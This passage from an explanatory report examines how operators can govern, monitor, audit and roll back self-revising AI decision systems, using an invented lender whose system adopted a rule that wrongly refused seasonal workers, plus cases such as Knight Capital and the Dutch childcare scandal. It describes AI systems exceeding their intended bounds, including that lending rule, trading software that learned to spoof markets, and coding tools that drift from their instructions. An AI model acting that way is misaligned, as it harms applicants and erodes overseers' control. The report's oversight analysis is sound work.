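| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

Opus 5.5 did worse with untested code than when it computed the returns directly, so the improvement came from testing and repairing the code. Even the perfect score leaves some doubt about rare cases, because the test returns ran only about 73% of the programs' branches, the paths the code takes in different circumstances. The researchers also compared 50 boxes from Opus 5.5's code with the human-written reference and proved 43 equivalent. Of the other seven, six were errors by the model and one was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

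Tax forms are an easy case because officials have already turned the law into concrete steps. Bae's hand-written program for company status agreed with only 89.1% of the disclosures overall, although missing facts, such as ownership details, seem to explain most of the gap. Part of the transitional provision has two plausible readings, and no official source settles which is right. Where the readings give different answers, the disclosures match Bae's in 130 cases and the other in 59. A program has to apply one reading to every company, so one misreading can affect many of them.

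The person who wrote the program will usually miss this kind of error when checking it. *Time as Structure* (2026) similarly notes that two versions of a rule in software will agree and both be wrong if they contain the same misread date. A lender should therefore test its legal rules against court rulings and regulators' decisions as well as answers from its own lawyers.

### A rule store outside the agent

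A lender whose agent follows written instructions can keep its legal rules on a separate server, where staff can edit them without retraining or redeploying the agent. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design. Before each significant action, software fetches the applicable rules and adds them to the agent's instructions. The agent then decides whether to proceed, correct its plan or refer the matter to a person.

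The researchers tested the design on a supermarket supply chain, running each of four scenarios ten times. The agent made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the checks added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. All 19 of its referrals to a person were justified, but it failed to refer a twentieth case, a $45,000 order that needed a manager's approval.

No scenario involved editing a rule. The closest was a rule that took effect during a supplier disruption, which the agent followed in all ten runs. The study therefore shows that an agent can usually follow rules from an outside store, but not how reliably it adapts when a rule changes. One error in 20 would also be too many for a legal limit. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a fixed check in ordinary code where an application needs certainty, and a 35% cap on repayments is easy to check that way.

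An outside store also cannot change what a model has learned. It can block a loan above the new limit, because the amount is visible in the result. But if a new law banned lenders from considering an applicant's postcode, an added instruction would not remove the influence of postcodes from the model's weights. The lender would have to retrain the model or stop using it.

### Decisions that are still pending

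A rule can also change between a check and the action that depends on it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) studies this problem for budgets and stock. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each ask to spend one more. If the software checks both requests before either payment is made, it approves both and the team spends 11. Human approval lengthens the gap, so the last credit may be gone by the time a manager agrees.

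Peng's system, MasuGate, prevents this by either repeating the check immediately before the payment or reserving the credit while the manager decides. In a test where other requests competed for the same budget, repeating the check prevented overspending but left every pending approval invalid, whereas no approvals became invalid when credit was reserved. In a scripted simulation of a purchasing process, which involved no language model, MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all of them valid. A setup with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, but 12.6 of those relied on outdated checks.

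A lender can reserve money for pending applications, but only the legislature can keep the old rule in force for them, through a transitional provision. The lender therefore has to recheck each application before deciding it, against the law that governs that application. If parliament had from the start protected people who applied before 1 June, a lender that rechecked the nurse's application against the latest limit would have wrongly refused it.

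Peng did not test a policy that changes while a request is waiting, so applying MasuGate to changes in law is an extrapolation. MasuGate's guarantee also requires every relevant change to pass through the system, but a new law reaches the lender's software only when someone enters it.

### A lawful rule that becomes unlawful

Suppose in March the lender's system adopts a rule of its own that refuses anyone who had a month without salary in the past year. The rule is lawful and passes the admission test. From 1 September, a new law requires lenders to disregard months of parental leave. The rule now unlawfully refuses some parents, but its text has not changed, so nothing prompts the lender to test it again. Searching the system's rules for the law's wording would not find it either, because the rule does not mention parental leave.

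Someone at the lender therefore has to watch for new laws and judgments and find the rules they affect. This is easier for rules that come from a legal text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes eligibility rules and cites the provision behind each one, so an employee could look up every rule that depends on an amended section. The lender's rule came from repayment data, so there is no provision to cite, but the lender can label its rules by the facts they use. A search for rules about salary history would then find this one.

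The next step is to test whether the rule conflicts with the new law. An employee can rerun past applications with the applicants' normal pay filled in for months of parental leave, changing nothing else. If the outcome changes, the system is still counting the leave against them. This test works for learned weights as well as written rules, but only for the kinds of cases it includes.

Automatic conflict detection would help, but operators should not assume it is ready. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) turned 13 US state laws on data breaches into code with good accuracy, but left conflict detection for future work.

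The lender also has to add the new legal requirement to the admission test, where the system cannot remove it. If the lender only deletes the rule, the system may propose the same rule again a month later, because the repayment data have not changed.

The protected cases need updating too. Suppose they include a loan with repayments at 38% of income, which the lender approved under the old limit and the borrower repaid. When the lender tries to introduce the 35% limit, the test will flag the change as spoiling a good result and may reject it, even though the law requires it. Each protected case should therefore include the date of the law under which its answer was correct.

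A statute often comes with notice, so the lender can run these tests over the summer and switch off the rule before 1 September. A court judgment may take effect without notice, and if the court finds that the rule was unlawful from the start, the lender also has to review every refusal since March.

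## Monitoring, outside audit and reversal

A rule change can pass its tests, receive a person's approval and comply with current law, and still harm people once it is in use. New applicants may differ from past ones, a supplier may change the data it sends, or the tests may not have covered the group that the rule affects most. An operator therefore has to watch each change after adopting it and be ready to withdraw it.

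### What to watch

Lenders watch defaults, but someone who borrows in March may not miss a payment until the autumn, and an applicant the lender refuses can neither repay nor default. If the invented lender had watched only defaults after 10 March, version 13 would have looked harmless for months and then successful, because it did reduce defaults.

Other measures react sooner:

| Measure | What a sudden change can reveal | When it appears |
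|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that each rule decides | The rule is meeting applicants or data that the tests did not include | Within a day or two |
| Missing or unusual inputs | A data supplier has changed a format | Within a day or two |
| Approval rate for each group | The rule harms one group | Days to months |
| Complaints and successful appeals | Individual refusals are wrong | Weeks |
| Defaults | The lender is approving people who cannot repay | Months |

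Complaints are a poor way to detect problems with short-lived rules. Ms A wrote to the lender on 20 April, 18 days after it had withdrawn the rule it used to refuse her.

### How long the harm takes to show

Under version 13, approvals of seasonal workers fall from 61% to 48%. The lender cannot see this on the first day, because approval rates also move by chance. A standard formula gives the number of decisions it needs from before the change, and again from after it:

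n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates before and after. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. With rates of 0.61 and 0.48, n is about 226.

The lender makes about 22 decisions a day on seasonal workers (500 in 23 days), so it needs a little over ten days to collect 226. By then it will have wrongly refused about 29 people, and the test will still have a one in five chance of missing the fall.

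| What the lender compares | Decisions needed after the change | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers, 61% to 48% | 226 | 10 |
| The same, treating 61% as known from a long history | 112 | 5 |
| All applicants, 65% to 62% | about 4,000 | 23 |
| Seasonal workers, if the fall were only to 58% | about 4,200 | 193 |

A lender that monitored only its overall approval rate would have needed the entire time version 13 was in use to notice anything. Using a long history as the baseline halves the delay, but seasonal workers' approvals probably vary over the year, so an annual average could mislead. The last row is the most worrying because a small harm to a small group can continue for half a year before this method detects it.

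Checking every day does not solve the problem. If the lender runs the test daily for 20 days as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 25%. The lender can demand stronger evidence at each check, but then it will take longer to notice real harm.

The lender could also apply the new rule to a random tenth of applicants and the old rule to the rest. Both groups would then apply in the same weeks, so the season could not explain a difference between them. The larger comparison group would reduce the number of seasonal workers needed under the new rule to about 128, of whom the lender would wrongly refuse about 17. But it would take two months to reach 128, and in the meantime the lender would treat similar people differently.

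Reading files reveals the problem faster here. Version 13 refuses more than four seasonal workers a day because of falling income. A reviewer who decided the first 20 of these cases under version 12's rules would approve about 13, and the lender would know within five days that something was wrong. A change to learned weights leaves no rule to search for, but the lender can run the old model in the background and have someone read the cases where the two models' decisions differ.

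### Instructions that wear off

A language model may not follow a written instruction as consistently over time as ordinary code applies a written rule. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, studied rule files, in which software developers tell AI coding tools how to work on a project. They selected 160 rule changes from open-source projects and had a language model judge whether the work before and after each change complied with the rule.

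In the five commits (saved batches of work) before a change, average compliance ranged from 39% to 50%. It rose to 76% in the commit that introduced the change, then fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits after it.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the tools follow a rule less closely when they have more text to process, and that some rules stop suiting the code over time. Their data cannot confirm either explanation. A developer who writes a rule may also fix the matching code in the same commit, which would raise the first figure however the tool behaves. The sample included only rules that a reader could check objectively in the files, so the results may differ for vaguer rules.

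Even so, about a third of the later work broke a rule that was in force. An auditor who finds an agent's instructions correct therefore knows little about what the agent does. The operator should rerun its admission test on the live agent at regular intervals, even if nobody has edited the rules. One developer in the survey used an easier check, writing rules that told the tool to address the user by particular titles, to detect when it had lost important instructions.

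### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). They must follow a written monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Of the Act's provisions, this last requirement best addresses the hospital case described earlier, where one vendor's improved risk score made another vendor's alarms worse.

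The article does not specify which groups a lender must count or how quickly it must detect harm. A plan to review overall approvals every quarter might seem adequate, but it would have missed version 13. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start to apply to credit scoring. The original text, still shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template. Banks and other financial institutions can build the monitoring into systems they already run under financial law, if this gives equivalent protection.

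A vendor of a scoring system cannot see whom its customers refuse unless those customers share the data. Article 72 mentions data from deployers, but a vendor that wants approval rates for each group should require them by contract.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the incident. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report. Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, which may include some banks, only have to report the breaches of fundamental rights.

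Version 13 might not count as a serious incident. EU discrimination law does not protect seasonal workers as such, so the lender would have to check whether the rule mainly affected a protected group, such as women or people of one ethnic origin. If it didn't, 65 wrongful refusals could go unreported. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited examples from the public, and cases like this one would be useful.

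*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this year's postponement as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, so it may not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. Even so, the two articles probably have little practical effect on lenders before December 2027, because both depend on a system being high-risk and Article 72 refers to requirements that do not yet apply.

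### What an outside auditor needs

A lender that monitors itself chooses what to count and whom to tell. An outside auditor can correct for this, but only with enough access.

The auditor needs the decision and change records, and a way to check that nobody has altered them, such as a log fingerprint stored elsewhere. These records show how each version treated the people who applied. To learn how a version would treat others, the auditor needs permission to run it on test cases, even if it has been retired. The auditor should supply some of the test cases and keep them secret, because a system that revises its own rules can adapt to any test used repeatedly.

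A yearly certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes its own rules. If the rules change every week, the version the auditor tested may be in force for only one week of the year. Version 13 lasted 23 days, so an audit of the live system on a random day of the year would have had a 6% chance of examining it.

Annual totals would also hide the wrongful refusals. At the same rate of applications, the lender decides about 7,900 cases from seasonal workers a year, so the 65 wrongful refusals would lower the group's approval rate for the year from 61% to 60.2%.

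An annual audit is more useful if it covers the amendment procedure and some of the retired versions. A random sample of ten of the 52 versions would include a particular bad one only 19% of the time. The auditor should therefore start with the versions that changed any group's approval rate the most, and calculate those rates from the raw records instead of accepting the lender's summary.

### New York's hiring audits

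Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use hiring software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer can publish a lower ratio and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

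*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two employers with the same software can reach different answers. They also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply, since publishing a poor result may invite a discrimination claim that costs more than the fines.

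Existing audits have gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown sex or race were taken into account. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If those 10 were all men and the other 40 all women, the ratio would be 0.59.

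Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results, so Gerchick and colleagues had to make their own copies. For software that changes, the most important comparison is between earlier and later audits. A public archive of dated audits would keep that comparison possible.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached DCWP. The department has agreed to carry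 out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Better enforcement would not resolve how to design the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

Calculating the impact ratio of seasonal workers for each version would have exposed the problem with version 13. Under that version, the lender approved 48% of seasonal workers and about 64% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.75, compared with 0.93 under version 12. But an audit like New York's would not examine seasonal workers as a group, and one that did would report a ratio of 0.92 if it used the whole year's decisions.

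### Software that supervises continuously

If a yearly audit is too slow, supervisors could read firms' data all the time. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose this for finance, with checks in four places:

- Software beside each model watches its behaviour and can stop it within milliseconds.
- Software at the firm combines data from all its models and enforces the firm's policies.
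- Software run by the regulator reads anonymised data from many firms and looks for patterns that no single firm could see.
- Independent auditors run their own checks.

The regulator could also send updates that firms' software would have to enforce, such as a new limit on bias. Each firm's log would link every control decision to the version of the policy in force at the time.

Pooling data across lenders could shorten the time needed to detect a harmful update. If five lenders of the same size installed the same update from one vendor, a regulator could collect 226 decisions on seasonal workers in about two days, instead of ten with one lender's data.

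The evidence for the proposal is thin. Its case study concerns spoofing, which means trying to move a market price by placing orders with no intention of trading. In earlier simulations, trading software learned to spoof by itself, and researchers reduced the spoofing by adding a second model to detect it or by changing the training. Kurshan and colleagues explain how such detectors could fit into their design, but they did not build the whole system or test the regulator's part of it. The simulations support putting checks beside a model more than they support continuous supervision from outside.

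The paper gives no cost figures. Firms would have to supply data in a standard form, which is harder for a small lender than for a large bank, and regulators would need staff to investigate alarms. If a regulator tested 20 groups at each of 1,000 lenders at the 5% significance level, every round of tests would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

Confidentiality can also conflict with oversight. Kurshan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to make it hard to work out any individual's data. Adding or subtracting five approvals hardly matters for a group of 4,000 applicants, but it could hide serious harm in a group of 20. The regulator must also be able to identify which firm's system triggered an alarm, so the data can't be fully anonymous.

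The hardest objection to answer is that firms and regulators may all miss the same harm. The proposal recommends varied designs and vendors to avoid common failures, but it also recommends standard libraries of checks. If every lender and the regulator used the same fair-lending check, and it did not count seasonal workers, continuous data would not reveal harm to those workers. The paper warns that tools built around traditional protected groups can overlook harm to others. Regulators could use some checks that firms do not, and also read a sample of individual refusals.

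### Why a rollback can fail

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the rule set. This can be risky even though the operator has used that version before, because the system's surroundings may have changed since.

An old rule may rely on a score that the lender has since recalibrated, or on a language model that its supplier has retired. The rule may also have become unlawful. If the lender has adopted five good rules since the bad one, restoring the version that preceded the bad rule also removes the good ones. A self-revising system may also have stored lessons learned under the bad rule, and these can survive the rollback and influence later decisions.

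Before adopting a change, the lender can reduce these risks by running the previous version on current data to confirm that it still works. It can also prepare a way to stop the system without restoring old software, such as sending every affected application to a human reviewer, though this is slow.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A US stockbroking firm, Knight Capital, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update, and its attempt to undo the update made things worse. People wrote and installed all the rules involved, so this was not a system revising itself, but the same mistakes are possible at any operator whose rules change. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US market regulator's order, gives the sequence:

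1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when these had filled the original.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when to stop, and did not test the function again.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
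4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop.

The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. While it was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which had a different meaning in the new code but activated Power Peg in the old code. The old code was still on those seven servers, so they began to run Power Peg too.

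Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. The main risk display depended on people watching it and could not stop orders. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

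Knight also had the annual certificate that the regulator's rule required, which its chief executive signed in March 2012. Because of a drafting error, the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Better wording would have made little difference, because Knight installed the faulty update four months later. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC press release (2013).

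### Reopening the refusals

Removing the faulty code sooner would have limited Knight's losses but could not have reversed trades already made. Similarly, version 14 protects people who apply from 2 April, but everyone refused under version 13 still has no loan.

The lender must therefore reopen the refusals of the 100 seasonal workers. Someone has to read all 100 files to find the 65 applicants a reviewer would have approved, which takes 50 hours at half an hour per file. The list of affected applicants will also include people in other kinds of work whose income fell twice.

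The lender should reopen the affected refusals without waiting for requests. Applicants can ask for a human review under the GDPR, but most will not know they have a good reason to, and only the lender can identify all of them. Neither Article 72 nor Article 73 of the AI Act explicitly requires a provider to reopen past decisions, so a provider could correct its system, file any required report and leave the refusals in place.

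A late approval may also not fully compensate the applicant. Suppose one of the 65 borrowed €5,000 elsewhere at 14% interest instead of the lender's 8%. Over a year without repayments, they would owe €300 more in interest, which a new offer from the lender would not cover. The lender could refund the extra interest or offer to take over the loan at 8%. It should judge each application on the facts as they stood in March, since the refusal itself may have damaged the person's finances, and then check whether anything has changed that would make the loan unaffordable now.

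The lender also has to correct any credit agency records of the refusals and mark the 100 cases in its own training data. Otherwise, a model that learns from past decisions would treat those cases as examples of people to refuse.

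## Who answers for a rule that no person wrote

The lender has to reopen its refusals and may owe some applicants money. If its system wrote version 13, the employees involved could object that they should not be blamed for a rule they would never have written. Philosophers have argued about this objection for more than twenty years, and regulators now have to answer it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

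In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel imagines an office tower whose lifts learn from the building's traffic. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing a meeting causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer replies that the lift changed its own settings after installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias thinks the manufacturer is right. In outline, the argument is:

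1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. When a machine changes its own rules in use, its maker and its operator cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. For some of the machine's actions, it would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers for them if it does not. A machine that learns in use soon stops matching any manual. It also learns by trial and error, so some of its mistakes are part of how it works rather than faults an engineer should have removed. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, so the gap in responsibility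 will widen.

The second premise is weaker for written rules than for learned weights. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct rules stored as symbols, and is more concerned about neural networks, which nobody can read this way. Version 13 was a single readable sentence. It did not mention seasonal workers, but the lender could have run it on past applications and seen approvals for those workers fall by 13 points.

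The lender could have run the same test on learned weights. Matthias considers such statistics no help, because a low error rate does not guarantee that the machine will get any particular case right. That standard is too high. Lenders have never known which borrowers will default, and people still hold them responsible for their lending policies. To answer for version 13, a manager needed to know that it would refuse many people who would have repaid, but not that Ms A would be one of them.

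### Several gaps, or none

Some philosophers reply that Matthias treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why they acted as they did.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public institution.
- In an active responsibility gap, people who design or use the machine no longer feel obliged to prevent harm.

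This reply challenges only the step from the two premises to the conclusion. A lack of knowledge and control may excuse someone from blame, but the lender still has to find out what happened and explain it. With good records, it can give Ms A a full account of version 13 even if no employee was at fault. So the reply refutes the general claim that nobody is responsible, but it does not close the culpability gap, which is the one Matthias mainly had in mind.

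The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. On his view, moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of agent, so Matthias's first premise is too rigid. People can respond to a harmful system by correcting, restricting or withdrawing it, much as they respond to each other's conduct. The lender responded to version 14 in this way. But the software can't repay an applicant's extra interest or be deterred by a fine, so holding it responsible does not help Ms A unless a person or company also answers to her.

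A third reply is that although nobody controlled the particular rule, somebody chose to use a machine that writes rules. This challenges the second premise by locating control at an earlier moment. Matthias anticipated it in a footnote, conceding that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point and adds that the manufacturer may have had no safe alternative to sell.

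The lender did have an alternative, since version 12 worked and the lender could have required a person to approve each new rule. The reply therefore succeeds in this case, but Reed and colleagues identify a limit to it in the law. People's responsibility for what their agents or machines do depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. A lender can easily foresee that software rewarded for cutting defaults will sometimes refuse good applicants. It may be unable to foresee a harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, and the culpability gap remains for that kind of harm.

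Somebody can pay for the harm even when nobody is to blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, although he notes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless. A loan applicant who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate has lost the same amount whether or not anyone deserves blame.

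### What regulators assume about firms

Financial and data protection regulators rely on assumptions close to Matthias's first premise. Reed and colleagues identify three: a firm can assess and control the risks of the technology it uses, people make the firm's decisions, and the firm can give reasons for those decisions. Autonomous AI weakens all three, partly because suppliers hold much of the relevant knowledge.

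Some regimes seem to avoid the problem by requiring results instead of care. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must comply and be able to show that it does. Reed and colleagues argue that deciding to use an autonomous system is a decision about how to process data, so the organisation cannot blame the system for what follows. In practice, the duty is less strict than it looks, because regulators often go easier on firms that followed official guidance and hesitate to punish an isolated failure in a well-run firm. Reed and colleagues describe the effective standard as due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty.

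They propose three remedies, the first of which is to extend regulation to suppliers. UK financial rules on outsourcing already require firms to make certain suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. A lender could ask for similar terms from the vendor of a self-revising system, including notice of known failings, though vendors will probably resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict. The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party, which brings it under direct supervision, but only if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The wrongful refusal of 65 seasonal workers would fall far short of that threshold. Microsoft funded the research, although this proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

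The second remedy is to judge the machine by whether it performs at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Version 13 fails this test on the 100 seasonal workers it refused, because a human reviewer would have approved 65 of them. The comparison is possible only because people used to decide these cases. A lender that has automated a task for ten years may have no reviewers left to compare with, unless it has kept sending some cases to people.

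Matching human accuracy may also be too low a standard. Ten reviewers will probably make mistakes about different people for different reasons, while a single rule with the same error rate may make all its mistakes about one group.

The third remedy is to supervise systems while they operate, probably with the help of software, instead of reviewing failures afterwards. The three remedies would give more of the people involved the knowledge and control they need to be held responsible fairly, though none would settle who deserves blame for a particular rule.

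### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax administration used a learning model to help choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model gave each new application a risk score by comparing it with past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Caseworkers checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, received no information about why an application had scored highly.

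A caseworker who opened such a file therefore knew that the computer had flagged it as suspicious, but not that nationality had contributed to the score. The caseworker controlled the individual check but lacked the knowledge needed to notice discrimination. Whoever selected the model's factors had that knowledge.

Reed and colleagues report that the tax administration argued in its defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, they write, because an organisation that deploys a decision system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. The authority's reasoning is the same as the third reply to Matthias.

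The defence was also weak because, although the model helped decide whom to investigate, people had written and enforced the rules that did much of the damage afterwards. Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

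The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, and in December the data protection authority announced a €2.75 million fine for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, since forums passed judgement and consequences followed. But the consequences came years after the harm began and fell on politicians and a public body, and one part of the state paid the fine to another.

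### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it reasonably needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

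The rule works well if a person makes the change. A lender that rewrites a vendor's scoring rules knows more about the new rules than the vendor does, so it makes sense for the lender to assess them. The drafters did not say who counts as making a modification when the system modifies itself.

At the invented lender, version 13 was probably a substantial modification. If the lender had bought the software, whether the lender or the vendor made that modification should depend on who controlled its adoption. If the vendor delivered the software with automatic adoption switched off and the lender switched it on, the lender caused the change much as if an employee had typed the rule, and should become the provider. If the vendor switched it on and gave customers no way to stop it, the vendor should remain the provider and answer for an unplanned modification of its own product.

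Many real cases will fall between these. CERRE's paper describes variants of the hiring tool example, including one in which the vendor replaces the underlying language model and one in which the customer changes the settings. If both happen in the same month, the combination may produce a harmful rule that neither change would have produced alone. Article 25 offers no way to divide a single provider's duties between the vendor and the customer. A contract can divide them, for example by requiring each party to test the combined system before changing its own part.

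### Liability for defective products

Article 25 determines who has to comply, but not who compensates the people harmed. The EU has had rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

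Suppose that in 2027 a hospital buys a device that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and keeps learning from the hospital's own patients. After six months it starts to miss one type of stroke, and a patient suffers permanent brain damage.

A court deciding whether the device was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer could not use its excuse under the directive, which treats a product's unforeseen changes to itself as a reason to examine its design more closely.

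Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of the stroke device therefore could not rely on the argument that the version it delivered worked perfectly. If the hospital had substantially modified the device outside the maker's control and put it back into service, the hospital could count as the manufacturer.

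The patient would struggle to prove any of this alone. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A maker that never stored the version in use on the day of the scan may have nothing to disclose. Even then, the court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, so poor records are a less reliable defence than they used to be.

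None of this helps Ms A, whose only loss is the extra €300 in interest she paid elsewhere. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data, but its recitals exclude claims for financial loss or discrimination alone.

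A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. For now, Ms A would have to rely on national law or on the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Under the GDPR, she would have to show that the lender committed a breach, and a harsh rule is not necessarily one.

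The Product Liability Directive also depends on national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't invoke the directive directly against a private company, although national courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The patient's position could therefore depend for a while on which country the hospital is in.

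### Named managers in UK finance

The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to name individuals who answer for particular parts of the business. A formal statement sets out each senior manager's responsibilities, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, approves the appointment.

A manager does not automatically answer for every failure in their area. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach or to keep the business under effective control.

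This avoids part of Matthias's problem, because a regulator can ask what the manager did without asking whether they could have predicted a particular decision. If a UK lender had adopted version 13, its head of lending could not defend the decision by saying that the software wrote the rule, but could do so by showing that the lender had tested the rule on past applications, compared groups and monitored the results.

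The regime gets harder to apply as people do less of the work. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report that the FCA's board commissioned on AI in retail finance, sets out five human roles:

| Human role | What the AI does | How well the regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Works alongside a person | Effectively |
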